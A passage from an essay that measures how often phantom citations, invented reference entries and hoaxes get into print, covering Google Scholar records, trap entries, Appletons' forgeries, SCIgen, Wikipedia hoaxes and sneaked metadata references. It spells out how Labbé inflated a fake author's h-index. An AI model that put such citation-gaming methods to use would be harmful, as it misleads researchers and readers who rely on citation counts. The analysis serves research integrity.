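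Misremembering must have produced other phantoms, but it is harder to document. When someone merges two papers, a later reader can compare the phantom citation with both originals. A misremembered title may not resemble any real one closely enough for the reader to work out what happened.

### Index records made from reference lists

A researcher who doubts a reference will often look it up in Google Scholar. That can make matters worse, because Google Scholar lists some works that it knows only from other people's references. As aarontay explains, a citation index is built in roughly four steps:

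1. It collects a set of scholarly works.
2. It extracts the references from each one.
3. It tries to match each reference to a work it already has.
4. It adds up the matches to give each work a citation count.

When the third step fails, Google Scholar can create a new record from the reference alone, with "[CITATION]" in front of the title. The record has no abstract and usually no link, because Google Scholar has never had access to the document. Its details are only as accurate as the references it came from, but it still accumulates citations like any other record.

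Most such records may be for real works. They let Google Scholar count citations to works that exist only in print, and aarontay's own blog posts have them. But a phantom can also get a record, with a citation count that makes the work look established. aarontay suspects that Google Scholar requires more than one citing work before it creates a record. If so, a phantom citation has to be copied at least once before the work gets a record. The record can then pass into library search systems and reference managers. Some library systems will offer to order a copy of the phantom through interlibrary loan. A chatbot that searches the web can be misled in a similar way.

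Other indexes handle unmatched references differently. The free indexes OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to show only references they can match to a work. Web of Science lists unmatched references in a separate search, which let Harzing count citations to an article that wasn't in the index.

aarontay's example is a phantom called "Education governance and datafication", supposedly by Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva, whose [CITATION] record showed 43 citations. Some of the citing papers bore the dates 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and aarontay took this as a sign that people had made the original mistake. But aarontay also warned that the citing papers came from very poor sources and that their dates might be wrong.

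They probably were. A reader who commented on the essay followed up 41 of the 44 citations then listed. Of these, 40 dated from 2024 or later and one from 31 December 2023. Metadata for the paper from "2021" showed that it was submitted in 2025, and the 2019 paper cited a different work by one of the two researchers. The citations gave at least 30 versions of the reference, including nine books with different subtitles and years, and four encyclopedia entries with different invented DOIs. Only three citations were identical.

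In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026), who edits an education journal, recounts coming across two of these versions in December 2025. A manuscript submitted to the journal cited a 2021 article of that title by Williamson alone, and a web search then turned up a reference to a 2022 article with the same title by Williamson and Piattoeva, in another journal. Neither article exists. Chatbots making up a new reference each time would very likely produce this much variety, whereas people copying one another's references would not. Aarontay's example is therefore weak evidence for phantom citations made by people, although the Salton and Van der Geer cases show that those existed.

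### One phantom or 398?

The ratio that Simkin and Roychowdhury used to study misprints can also be applied to phantom citations. When people copy a false reference, a few versions of it account for many of the citations.

| False reference | Distinct versions | Citations | Citations per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Geer (phantom) | 1, apart from small variations | 398 by 2017 | About 400 |
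| Salton's overview (phantom) | 2 | At least 10 | At least 5 |
| Kosterlitz and Thouless, misprinted (garbled) | 45 | 196 | 4.4 |
| "Education governance and datafication" (phantom, probably from chatbots) | At least 30 | 41 | At most 1.4 |

How common human phantoms seem depends heavily on whether one counts the citing papers or the phantoms themselves. Harzing's shares imply that about 240 of the 398 citing papers were in Procedia, or about one in 350 of the nearly 85,000 papers it had published since 2009. A Lancet study quoted in Leiter Reports' *Frequency of fabricated references (probably AI generated) in biomedical papers* (2026) found a fabricated reference in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers from 2023. By this measure, a single leftover sample affected a larger share of Procedia papers than chatbots had of biomedical papers by 2023. Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations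 in scientific articles* (2026) reports that the rate among papers with authors at Dutch universities rose from one in 1,400 in 2023 to one in 200 in 2026.

The comparison reverses if we count each phantom only once. Van der Geer is one invention in 85,000 Procedia papers. The Lancet study found 4,046 fabricated references in 2.5 million papers. If each phantom appeared ten times, that would still be about one invention per 6,200 papers. Procedia surely contains other phantoms that nobody has counted, so the true gap is smaller than this.

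Harzing examined Procedia because the phantom was so common there, so it is also a poor guide to the literature as a whole. About 40 of the citing papers were in well-established journals, most of them Elsevier's. Harzing guesses that Elsevier had published hundreds of thousands of articles since 2006. If the total were 200,000, one article in 5,000 would have cited the phantom, and the rate would be lower if the total were higher.

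A reader who wants to know how likely a published paper is to contain a phantom should count every citing paper, however the reference got there. But a comparison with a model that writes references from memory should count each invention once, because it depends on how often people invent sources. Counting every citing paper would treat 398 authors who failed to delete the same line as if each had made up a source.

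Hand checks such as Sassen's don't separate invented references from copied ones. A random sample of references is more likely to include a phantom that many authors have copied than one that appeared once. If three references in 1,000 cite phantoms, and each phantom has five citations on average, people would have invented only 0.6 works per 1,000 references and copied the other 2.4 references.

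Nobody knows how many papers cite the average phantom, and the famous cases make the number seem higher than it is. Harzing's phantom attracted attention because hundreds of papers cited it, while a phantom in a single reference list usually goes unnoticed. The "Heimdallr" reference in the 2022 security paper was found only because Xu and colleagues were checking thousands of papers. Sassen's four doubtful references may also have been one-offs. Many identical copies of a phantom therefore suggest that people have been copying it or reusing a template, but a phantom that occurs only once could have come from a person or a machine.

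## Why did reference works print invented entries, and how many?

Compilers of dictionaries, encyclopedias, directories and maps have sometimes deliberately included made-up entries, to catch people copying their work or to amuse readers. A contributor to one large biographical dictionary probably made up biographies for the pay. For a few of these cases we also have a total, so we can calculate the rate of invented entries.

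### Traps for copyists

The New Columbia Encyclopedia of 1975 has an entry on an invented person, Lillian Virginia Mountweazel, described as a fountain designer who took up photography and died in an explosion while on assignment for Combustibles magazine. Thirty years later Richard Steins, one of the volume's editors, explained the entry to Henry Alford of the New Yorker: "If someone copied Lillian, then we'd know they'd stolen from us." Language Hat's *esquivalience or releasing giant turtles* reproduces the passage.

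Such traps are a good way to detect copying, because two compilers won't independently invent Mountweazel. A match between true entries proves little, since two honest compilers who describe the same river or word will write similar entries. Simkin and Roychowdhury's work on repeated misprints relies on the same reasoning. Mapmakers have used trap streets, which are invented streets or real ones with a false bend.

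The editors of the New Oxford American Dictionary planted the invented word "esquivalience" in their 2001 edition. *Esquivalence and Other Mountweazels* (2005) gives their definition, "the willful avoidance of one's official responsibilities", and their suggestion that the word might come from French. The fake became public only in 2005, after word leaked that the second edition contained an invented word beginning with e. According to Curzan's *Dictionaries and the idea of "real words"* (2014), Alford then searched all 3,128 entries under that letter and consulted six lexicographers. Quill and Quire's *On the falsification of books* (2005) adds that the experts saw a shortlist of six words and that most picked the same one, which the editor-in-chief, Erin McKean, confirmed. Even specialists who knew there was a fake and had only six candidates did not all agree on it. Gruber (2005) mentions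 that the word later turned up on Dictionary.com, so the trap did catch a copy.

*"esquivalience" is out* (Horn, 2005) quotes an exchange with McKean in which Thomas Paikeday, another lexicographer, objected to the practice. He argued that lexicographers should describe what exists, just as an anatomist may not invent an organ, however plausible. By then McKean had agreed to delete the word. One rare invented word does little harm, but Paikeday has a point, because a reader who looks up an unfamiliar word can't tell that it was invented.

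A trap can also become real. In the 1930s two mapmakers invented a town in New York State and scrambled their initials to name it Agloe. In 1950 someone built a shop at the spot and called it the Agloe General Store, after the name on the map. The county came to treat Agloe as a real place, so another mapmaker could then include it without having copied anyone.

Publishers seldom admit how many fictitious entries they plant to detect copying, but a lawsuit produced a partial count. Rural Telephone Service, a Kansas phone company, sued Feist Publications for using its white pages without permission in a larger regional directory. According to the US Supreme Court's 1991 opinion in *Feist Publications, Inc v. Rural Telephone Service Company, Inc*, Rural's directory had approximately 7,700 listings. Feist's had 46,878, of which 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four that Rural had invented.

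Four invented listings in 7,700 is 0.05%, or one in about 1,900. This is a minimum, because Feist dropped Rural's listings outside its area, leaving 4,935. If Rural had spread its invented listings evenly, four in 4,935 (0.08%) would imply about six in the whole directory. The true number may be higher, since Feist's staff investigated the remaining listings and may have removed other invented ones.

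Dividing the number of copied traps by the 1,309 identical listings would give 0.3%, or about 24 traps in the whole directory, but that is probably far too high. Feist added street addresses to most listings, so those no longer matched Rural's. Feist's staff could hardly have found a street address for an invented subscriber, so the traps were more likely than real listings to stay identical.

Feist had hired people to verify the listings, but at least four fakes got past them. We can't calculate the share they missed without knowing how many of the 4,935 listings were fake, which Rural presumably knew. Google later ran a similar test with a known total. In 2010 it attached unrelated web pages to about 100 nonsense queries, and nine of those pages later appeared as the top result for the same queries on Microsoft's Bing. A trap can prove that copying took place, but a low count of copied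 traps doesn't show that little was copied.

Rural lost its case because the court held that a plain alphabetical list of names and numbers was not original enough for copyright. The four fakes proved that Feist had copied the listings, but the copying did not break the law.

One fake among 3,128 "e" words is 0.03%, which probably overstates the rate for the whole dictionary, because Alford searched that letter after hearing that it contained a fake. Like Rural's 0.05%, the figure is evidence of how much deliberate fiction a publisher will tolerate, not of carelessness. The editors could have kept a list of their traps and had every reason to choose ones that would do little harm.

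### Jokes, and one accident

The German medical dictionary Pschyrembel has an entry on the stone louse, *Petrophaga lorioti*, a rock-eating animal invented by the humorist Loriot. The publisher removed the entry in 1996 but restored it the next year after readers protested, adding a passage on the animal's role in the fall of the Berlin Wall. The entry reportedly began as a copyright trap, so an invented entry can be both a joke and a trap.

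Other joke entries were less obvious. The first volume of Der Neue Pauly, a German encyclopedia of the ancient world, appeared in 1996 with a deadpan article on "apopudobalia", an invented Roman sport that closely resembled football. The first printing of the New Grove Dictionary of Music and Musicians (1980) included two invented composers, the Italian Guglielmo Baldini and Dag Henrik Esrum-Hellerup, who was credited with a small amount of flute music and whose surname combines the names of a Danish village and a suburb of Copenhagen. The publisher dropped both from later printings.

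Specialists usually recognise these entries as jokes, and believing in an invented Danish flute composer is unlikely to harm anyone. But people mostly consult an encyclopedia about things they don't know, so they may not recognise a joke written in the same sober style as the entries around it. Rupert Hughes's Music Lovers' Encyclopedia of 1903 ended with "zzxjoanw", supposedly a Māori word for a drum. The entry survived in new editions until the 1950s, although Māori does not use j, x or z.

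Dictionaries can also print invented words by accident. In 1886 the philologist Walter Skeat named these "ghost words". They usually begin when someone misreads a text or a note. The best known is "dord", which Webster's New International Dictionary defined in 1934 as density in physics and chemistry. An editor had noted on a slip that "D or d" could be an abbreviation for density, and a colleague read the letters as a single word. Another editor noticed in 1939 that "dord" had no etymology, but corrected copies didn't reach readers until the 1940s.

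"Dord" is closer to a phantom citation than any of the joke entries, because the people who printed it thought it was a real word. It resembles the case of Dr Uplavici, whose name began as the title of a paper. We can't calculate a rate from it, though. One known ghost word in a very large dictionary is only a minimum, and nobody has searched the rest for others as Alford searched the letter e.

| Invented item | First printed | How it came to light | Delay |
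|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Richard, a peak on county maps in the United States | Early 1970s | Unclear; a draftsman named Richard had probably added it | 2 years |
| "Esquivalience" | 2001 | A leak, then a search of one letter | 4 years |
| "Dord" | 1934 | An editor noticed the missing etymology | 5 years |
| "Zzxjoanw" | 1903 | The spelling is impossible in Māori | Over 50 years in print |

These delays are probably shorter than the average for all invented entries, because a table like this can include only those that someone has exposed. The delays for undetected entries are still growing.

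### The invented lives in Appletons' Cyclopaedia

D. Appleton published Appletons' Cyclopaedia of American Biography in six volumes between 1887 and 1889. It includes an article on Rudolf Ingulf von Köln, a German merchant who supposedly found gold in California, published a *Kosmographie von Amerika* in Vienna in 1779, and became one of the best German sculptors of his century. Jackson Williams (2021) concludes in *Appletons' Cyclopaedia and a Mysterious Literary Hoax* that he never existed. Dozens of other explorers, missionaries and scholars in the work never existed either, nearly all of them supposedly active in Latin America.

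*Some Phantom Jesuits* (Cantillon, 1938), written by a Jesuit, gives the fullest account of how this happened. The managing editor, Rossiter Johnson, had a salaried staff of nine and also paid outside contributors by the space they filled. Both groups could add biographies nobody had assigned them, and the editors checked articles only for form. A contributor who invented a missionary therefore earned as much as one who spent days researching a real one, and ran little risk of discovery.

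The inventions include phantom citations in the strict sense. Cantillon reprints the articles on 44 Jesuits he judged false. These articles credit their subjects with roughly a hundred books and manuscripts that he could not trace. The forger often borrowed details from real books. For example, Nicholas Piet Hermstaedt, an invented Dutch missionary, is credited with a 1611 grammar of a Brazilian language. Its title is almost the same as that of a real grammar José de Anchieta published in 1595. Other works by Hermstaedt are said to have appeared in a collection printed in Rome in 1677. A book with that title exists, but it is a bibliography of Jesuit writers, dated 1676, and it does not mention him.

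Some of the articles could be identified as fake because they repeated each other. Cantillon noticed that most of them used the same formula, in which the subject "became a Jesuit" and "was attached to the South American missions". Two German priests had the same adventures with Aztec hieroglyphs and wrote books with the same titles. Some dates were also impossible, such as a Swiss Jesuit's arrival in Brazil in 1536, four years before the order was founded.

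Cantillon was sure that the forger was William Christian Tenner, a contributor to volumes three to six who gambled and later went to prison for forging letters to publishers, but the evidence is circumstantial. Johnson denied that Tenner or anyone else on the staff was responsible, arguing that they were well paid, and thought the articles must have come from some earlier work. Another suspect is Hermann Ritter, whom the publisher listed as the source of articles on South and Central Americans from volume three onwards. Jackson Williams doubts that money, a practical joke or regional pride can explain such elaborate detail, and suspects that the writer enjoyed inventing. Contributors were paid by the space their articles filled, so money is the most likely motive, but nobody has proved it.

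The number of known fakes has grown with each search. The Cyclopaedia names over 20,000 people from the United States, several thousand from the rest of the Americas and nearly 1,000 foreigners, so the shares below use an assumed total of 25,000 entries.

| Year | Who searched, and where | Fakes known by then | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | John Hendley Barnhart, botanists | 14 | 0.06% |
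| 1937 | Margaret Castle Schindler, mainly the letter H | 47 | 0.19% |
| 1938 | Cantillon, Jesuits in all six volumes | 96 | 0.38% |
| Now | Later readers | 146 | 0.58% |

Searchers found the invented entries they had the expertise to recognize. Barnhart, a botanical bibliographer, wrote in *Some Fictitious Botanists* (1919) that he could be certain only about men who were supposed to have been famous botanists. He listed four more as doubtful, two of whom later proved to be real. Cantillon's total of 96 includes all four.

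Cantillon made at least one mistake. He called the entry on Antonio de Solís "the boldest of all the hoaxes", but Solís was a well-known Spanish dramatist and historian. The entry wrongly made him a Jesuit, and Cantillon mainly checked whether a man's books appeared in the standard bibliography of Jesuit writers, so Solís was what a reference check would call unmatched but real. Such errors may help explain why *The Spurious Articles In Appleton's Cyclopaedia of American Biography* (Dobson, 1993) credited earlier writers with finding only 84 forgeries, fewer than Cantillon had claimed. Dobson added four more.

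The fakes were spread very unevenly around the 0.58% average. Cantillon counted 156 genuine Jesuits beside his 44 suspects, so about one Jesuit life in five was false. He found no fakes in volume one and 39 in volume three. The forger chose subjects American readers knew least about, and cited supporting documents in places they were unlikely to look, such as the archives of the French navy.

The share of invented entries could be even higher for a single contributor. The Cyclopaedia credits Tenner with 13 articles on real people. If he also wrote all 146 fakes, about nine in ten of his known articles were invented, although he may have written other genuine ones without credit.

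This makes Appletons' the closest example among reference works to a human generation rate. Someone had to fill space on subjects he knew only partly, and he combined real places, names and titles into plausible new ones, which the editors printed without checking. The main difference from an accidental phantom is that he invented them knowingly, so the figures show how much one dishonest writer could get into print, not how often an honest one makes mistakes. They also come from a single case. Dobson calls it "perhaps unique" as a case of such inventions getting into an encyclopedia, which is too strong given Mountweazel and Esrum-Hellerup, but no other known case comes near it in scale.

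### How many are still undiscovered?

Barnhart had noticed suspicious entries by 1909, some twenty years after publication, but waited another ten years to expose them. He explained that people ignored the articles at first and they did no particular harm, but that he wrote once scientific biographies and bibliographies had begun to rely on them. The Catholic Encyclopedia had copied one of them, a largely false account of the real missionary Rafael Ferrer, nearly word for word. The entry on Ingulf von Köln went unexposed for much longer. Dobson listed him as suspicious in 1993, and Jackson Williams declared him an invention in 2021, 134 years after he first appeared in print.

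When two people search the same work independently, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in this way. If one search finds a fakes, another finds b, and c are on both lists, the estimated total is

a × b / c.

Barnhart listed 18 fakes, including doubtful ones. The staff of Sabin's Dictionary, a bibliography of books about America, later found 17, two of which were already on his list. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 fakes, or 119 if we count only Barnhart's 14 firm cases. Only 33 were known at that point, so readers could have inferred from the overlap that about a hundred more had not been found.

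The present total of 146 lies between the two estimates partly by luck. If the overlap had been three instead of two, the first estimate would have been 102, and if it had been one, 306. The method also assumes that being on one list did not affect a fake's chance of being on the other. That assumption seems fair, because Barnhart searched by profession and the Sabin staff seem to have searched mainly under the letter V.

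The list may be incomplete. Six more articles are suspected of being fake, and one of the botanists Barnhart doubted was confirmed as an invention only in 2025. The Gale Research Company reissued the whole Cyclopaedia in 1968, almost fifty years after Barnhart's warning, without correcting the false biographies.

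## How often did hoaxes and frauds with invented sources get past the gatekeepers?

The editors of Appletons' Cyclopaedia let in at least 146 invented biographies, but nobody knows how many others they rejected, so we can't say how good they were at catching them. A planned hoax can avoid this problem because the hoaxer knows how many fakes went out. If someone sends out ten bogus papers and journals accept six, the pass-through rate is 60%. That rate measures how often checkers miss fakes, not how often authors invent sources, so it would be the same whether one author in ten does so or one in a million.

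The most famous academic hoax is of little use for judging phantom citations. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published a parody in Social Text, a journal of cultural studies, which declared physical reality a social construct and drew political lessons from quantum gravity. The editors printed it without consulting a physicist. But as Sokal explained in *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, every work he cited was real and every quotation accurate. The nonsense was in the argument, so checking the references would not have exposed it. Sokal also made only one submission, and one acceptance in one attempt is compatible with any acceptance rate for such hoaxes above about 2.5%.

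### A fake paper for 304 publishers

John Bohannon, a reporter for the journal Science, ran a much larger test in 2013. He wrote a paper about a lichen chemical that supposedly fought cancer, and made the experiments so flawed that the results were meaningless. According to Science's *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, any reviewer who knew more than school chemistry and could read a simple graph should have noticed the flaws. He sent versions of the paper to journals from 304 open-access publishers, which make articles free to read and often charge authors instead. He also invented the paper's authors and their institutions, such as Ocorrafoo Cobange of the Wassee Institute of Medicine, as Hawkes (2013) noted in *Spoof research paper is accepted by 157 journals*.

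When Science went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it, so 62% of the 255 journals that had decided accepted it. Of the other 49, 29 seemed to be abandoned and 20 were still considering the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013). The usual summary, that more than half accepted it, is based on all 304 journals, including the abandoned ones, which couldn't accept or reject anything. The 20 pending cases could have moved the 62% only to somewhere between 57% and 64%. At least two more acceptances did arrive, Bohannon said in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Post Open Access Sting* (2013).

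The choice of targets affects the 62% figure more than the pending cases do. Bohannon took 137 of the 304 publishers, or 45%, from a list of possibly predatory publishers kept by Jeffrey Beall, a librarian. (Predatory publishers take authors' fees and do little or no reviewing.) The rest came from a general directory of open-access journals, so the 62% doesn't come from a random sample of journals. Brembs objected on his blog the day after the article appeared that Bohannon had sent nothing to subscription journals as a control. The objection is fair, because without a control group the result can't show that open-access journals check less carefully than others. It does show that over 150 journals accepted work from a person and an institute that did not exist.

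Bohannon used fake papers to test whether reviewers notice bad science. An editor might miss bad science but still look up every reference in a database, or might catch it without checking the references.

### Papers written by a program

SCIgen, a program that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released in 2005, generates computer science papers that look normal at a glance. It fills slots in hand-written sentence patterns with jargon chosen at random. It can also make up graphs and bibliographies, so a machine was producing phantom citations 17 years before ChatGPT. The students wanted to test conferences that seemed to accept anything. Other people then used the program to get papers published.

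In 2014 publishers withdrew more than 120 SCIgen papers. Springer, one of the publishers, confirmed to Scientific American that the conference proceedings had been through peer review. Cabanac and Labbé (2021), in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, then searched systematically and found 243 such papers from 19 publishers. They estimate that SCIgen wrote 75 in every million papers in computing and information science, or about one in 13,000. Publishers had formally retracted 12 of the 243 and quietly removed 34. They were still distributing the other 197 without warning, and sometimes charging for them.

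More papers have turned up since. In 2021 IOP Publishing decided to retract five. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracting five papers because of clear evidence* (2021) reports that the publisher was still trying to establish whether the authors were genuine. The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener* puts the later total at more than 280.

The estimate of 75 per million is SCIgen's share of published computing papers. We can't work out what share of SCIgen submissions got through, because nobody knows how many were rejected. But the estimate does give a rough upper limit on the phantom references that SCIgen contributed. If every SCIgen paper kept its made-up bibliography, and these bibliographies were as long as those of other papers, then 75 in every million computing references, or 0.0075%, would be phantoms from SCIgen. That is about a quarter of the rate of untraceable references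 (0.03%) that Xu and colleagues found in computing conference papers, although the conferences in their sample are more selective.

SCIgen's real contribution of phantom citations was smaller, because some users edited the bibliographies. Cabanac and Labbé found SCIgen papers in which someone had inserted genuine references, apparently to raise the citation counts of the works cited. Phantom citations don't serve that purpose, because no real author gains from them. Fraud of this kind therefore tends to produce fake papers with real references, which a search for phantom citations will miss.

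Labbé had already demonstrated how fake papers can inflate a citation count. In 2010 he invented a computer scientist called Ike Antkare ("I can't care") and gave him a career in three steps:

1. A modified version of SCIgen wrote 100 papers by Antkare. Each one cited all 100, including itself.
2. Labbé added one more document that cited only real papers, and made each of the 100 cite that document. Google Scholar would index a paper only if it cited something already in the index, so this link let the whole set in.
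3. He put the files on a web page and waited for Google's software to collect them.

A researcher's h-index is the largest number h for which h of their works have at least h citations each, so a hundred papers with a hundred citations each should give an h-index of 100. Scholarometer, a tool that calculated rankings from Google Scholar's data, gave Antkare an h-index of 94, which made him the 21st most highly cited scientist on its list, 15 places above Einstein. The report on the experiment, *Ike Antkare one of the great stars in the scientific firmament* (Antkare, 2010), carries the invented author's name. However, the ISSI Newsletter, a periodical on the measurement of science, published an article with almost the same title under Labbé's name.

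Antkare's papers are hard to classify. One reference places his "Analysis of the Internet" in volume 258 of the Journal of Bayesian, Event-Driven Communication. No such journal article exists, but a search for the title would have led to a file containing a paper of that name, so an audit that checked only titles would have passed the reference.

Labbé had hardly any gatekeeper to fool, and others have since repeated the trick. The magazine Pesquisa FAPESP describes a set of 12 papers credited to a cat named Larry and another 12, by invented researchers, that cited them. Within two weeks Google's software had counted the citations but missed one of the cat's papers, so Larry had 11 papers, 132 citations and an h-index of 11. According to Library Learning Space (2024), a team at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus invented an expert on fake news, whose papers were written by ChatGPT and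 who reached an h-index of 19. Richardson (2025) writes that, 15 years after Antkare, Google Scholar still appears to have done nothing to prevent such manipulation, and describes a business that exploits the same weakness to sell citations.

### How long hoaxes last on Wikipedia

Wikipedia records every change to every article, so researchers can measure how long its gatekeepers take to catch a hoax. Since November 2007, volunteers called patrollers have looked at each new article and marked it as legitimate or flagged it as suspicious. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, collected all 21,218 English Wikipedia articles that had gone through patrol, been flagged as hoaxes, and been deleted after other editors agreed. They measured how long each article lasted between patrol and flagging.

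| Time since patrol | Share of these hoaxes not yet flagged |
|---|---|
| One hour | 10% |
| One day | 8% |
| One week | 6% |
| One month | 4% |
| One year | 1% |

The first check, by patrollers, catches most hoaxes. Kumar and colleagues count 12,901 hoaxes that patrollers flagged correctly and 2,692 that they did not, so about one in six got past patrol. A hoax that lasts a day has about an even chance of lasting another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year.

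Most of the 1,175 hoaxes that lasted at least a week had few readers. The typical one received three views a day, slightly fewer than a genuine article created on the same day. But 24 hoaxes had more than 10,000 views each before anyone flagged them.

All these figures leave out hoaxes that nobody has caught, so both the pass-through rate and the survival times are too low. Kumar and colleagues found some of these hoaxes by training software on the known ones and running it on the rest of Wikipedia. One was an article on Steve Moertel, supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo, which had stayed up for six years and 11 months. The software can only find hoaxes that resemble the ones people had already caught, so we can't use it to work out how many remain.

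They also tested how well ordinary readers could spot a hoax. They matched 64 hoaxes that had lasted at least a month and had regular readers with 64 genuine articles of similar length and appearance. Paid volunteers saw a hoax and a genuine article side by side and had to pick the hoax without searching the web. Ten people judged each of 320 pairs. The volunteers were right 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They would have scored about the same if they had recognised the hoax in a third of the pairs and guessed in the rest.

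The readers tended to suspect short articles with few links, although the hoaxes in this sample were usually the longer ones. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) also found that hoaxes differ from genuine articles in some ways but have about as many links. The software of Kumar and colleagues scored 86% on the same pairs because it could use information the readers lacked, such as the article creator's earlier edits. With only the article's appearance to go on, it scored 47%, no better than guessing. A reader who judges a reference by whether it looks right is in a similar position.

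Some hoaxers also create false support for their inventions. Among hoaxes that lasted, 24% were first mentioned in another Wikipedia article less than an hour before the hoax appeared, compared with under 5% of genuine articles. Anonymous users added 45% of those first mentions, compared with 19% for genuine articles. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of these users were the hoaxers.

In 2007 an anonymous author posted a long, heavily footnoted Wikipedia article on the "Bicholim conflict", a fictitious war between the Portuguese rulers of Goa and the Maratha Empire in 1640 and 1641. Reviewers gave it "good article" status, which only a small fraction of articles have, and it kept that status for about five years. In 2012 an editor looked for the books it relied on and found that the main ones did not exist, which makes them phantom citations in the strict sense.

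A Wikipedia hoax can survive exposure if someone outside Wikipedia has repeated it. In 2011 the cartoonist Randall Munroe coined the word "citogenesis" for a process in which someone adds an unsourced false statement to Wikipedia, a hurried writer copies it into a book or newspaper, and a Wikipedia editor then cites that book or newspaper as the source. An invented Australian Aboriginal god called Jar'Edo Wens reached at least the second stage, because a nonfiction book had listed him among real gods before the hoax came to light in March 2015. If an editor had then cited that book, the reference would have passed every check described so far, because the book exists, its details are correct, and it contains the false claim.

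### Writers who invented their authorities

Ancient writers had no patrollers or reviewers to get past, so their surviving inventions are evidence about individual authors, not gatekeepers. The Historia Augusta is a collection of lives of Roman emperors from Hadrian onwards. The manuscripts attribute it to six authors writing around the year 300, but most scholars now think one person wrote all of it several decades later. The author quotes well over a hundred letters, speeches and decrees of the Senate, nearly all of them apparently made up. He also cites dozens of historians and biographers whom no other ancient writer mentions. The one he cites most, Aelius Junius Cordus, appears more than twenty times, mostly as a source for trivial or absurd details about an emperor's habits.

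On Rivers, a Greek work that its manuscript wrongly attributes to Plutarch, follows a similar method. The writer explains how each of 25 rivers got its name, typically because an unhappy person jumped into it, and then describes the marvellous plants and stones of the district. The writer names an authority for many of these stories, often with a title and book number. Most of these authorities are unknown elsewhere, or appear only in another collection falsely attributed to Plutarch.

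Probably well over half of the otherwise unknown authorities in each work are fictitious, a far higher rate than in any sample of modern references. This can't be a firm number, because most ancient literature is lost and a real historian whose books have all disappeared looks exactly like an invented one. Unmatched modern references pose the same problem, but the catalogues for checking them are much better. For the ancient works, scholars have to argue from patterns, as Cantillon did with the Jesuits in Appletons'. They ask whether the authorities turn up only where the story is fantastic, and whether the stories all follow one formula. Even so, many took Cordus for a real biographer until well into the twentieth century, about 1,500 years after someone invented him.

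These two works are known for their inventions, which is the only reason people discuss the authorities they cite. They show how far a single writer could go, but not how often Greek and Roman writers in general made up a source.

The best-known modern case among historians involves archives instead of books. In *Arming America* (2000), Michael Bellesiles of Emory University argued that guns were uncommon in early America. Part of his evidence was a count of guns in more than 11,000 probate inventories, lists of the property people left when they died. He had published an earlier version of the argument in a leading history journal in 1996, and the book won the Bancroft Prize, one of the main awards for American history. Other scholars then tried and failed to reproduce his figures. He said he had used San Francisco inventories from the 1850s, but the earthquake and fire of 1906 had apparently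 destroyed them. He said a flood in his office building had ruined most of his notes.

Emory asked three historians from other universities to investigate. In 2002 they concluded that they could not prove Bellesiles had invented his research in California. But they found parts of his work unprofessional and misleading, and said his integrity was seriously in question. Bellesiles, who denied fabricating evidence, resigned from Emory, and Columbia University withdrew the prize.

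A journal, a publisher and a prize jury had all accepted the probate figures. None of them would normally have sent someone to a county archive, so archival sources are safer to invent than published articles. The case doesn't provide a rate, though, because the committee never established how many of the inventories Bellesiles had really read, and nobody has checked a random sample of other historians' archival notes in the same way.

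### References that exist only in the metadata

A reference can also reach the citation databases without passing an editor or reviewer. When a publisher registers an article with Crossref, the largest agency that issues DOIs, it usually also sends the article's reference list, which citation databases use to count citations. Crossref does not check that list against the article.

In 2022 several researchers noticed an article that had collected 107 citations in under two months, although only 62 people had downloaded it. The papers that supposedly cited it did not mention it. In *Sneaked references* (2023), Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues traced most of these citations to three journals from one Indian publisher. One article in those journals lists seven references, but the publisher had registered 47 for it. Dimensions, a citation database, showed 13, none of them among the original seven.

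A comparison of the reference lists in 3,506 articles with the references registered for them found that at least 5,978 of the 65,836 registered references, or 9.1%, were not in the articles. All of these were registered for just 230 of the articles. Two researchers benefited most, with 3,103 and 1,564 extra citations. Not every surplus reference was planted. In one case, the publisher had registered the same 27 genuine references four times.

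These are almost the reverse of phantom citations, because the cited work exists but the paper never cited it. A reader who checks the printed reference list won't notice a problem. Software that searches for each registered title won't detect one either, because it will find them all.

Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of metadata manipulations*, found a much larger case in another journal, where the records of 2,782 articles, all registered between March and November 2024, contained 80,205 surplus references. Those records made up 86% of the journal's records that had any reference list. Every surplus reference pointed to the journal itself, and a single paper received 6,059 of them. More than half of these must be repeats within the same record, since only 2,782 records were affected. The two databases that Besançon and colleagues checked listed about 1,700 and 1,800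 citations for that paper, presumably because they count each citing article once.

Repetition on that scale could come from a crude attempt to inflate the count or from a faulty script, and Besançon and colleagues say they could not tell which. They think a malfunction is more likely at a laser dentistry journal, whose publisher had padded every article's reference list to exactly 155 entries from the same standing list. In either case, the articles' authors may not have known about it.

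Nobody knows how common the practice is. Besançon and colleagues compared registered and extracted reference lists for 47 million documents, and about 4.2 million had noticeably more references registered than their software could find in the article. But the software often missed genuine references, especially those in separate supplementary files, so they couldn't tell which of the extra references were planted. The rates of 9.1% and 86% come from journals that someone had already noticed because of an implausible citation count.

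### From fakes in print to fakes submitted

The figures that these cases yield measure different things, and the way each case came to notice pushes its figure in a particular direction.

| Case | What it measures | Figure | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohannon's spoof | Pass-through, per editorial decision | 157 of 255 (62%) | Probably too high for journals in general, since 45% of the publishers were already suspect |
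| Wikipedia patrol | Pass-through, per detected hoax | 2,692 of 15,593 (17%) | Too low, since undetected hoaxes are missing |
| Wikipedia hoaxes | Survival beyond a year | 1% | Too low, for the same reason |
| SCIgen | Publication rate, per computing paper | 75 per million | Too low if the detector missed many; submissions unknown |
| Historia Augusta | One author's inventions, per quoted document | Nearly all | Known because it is extreme |

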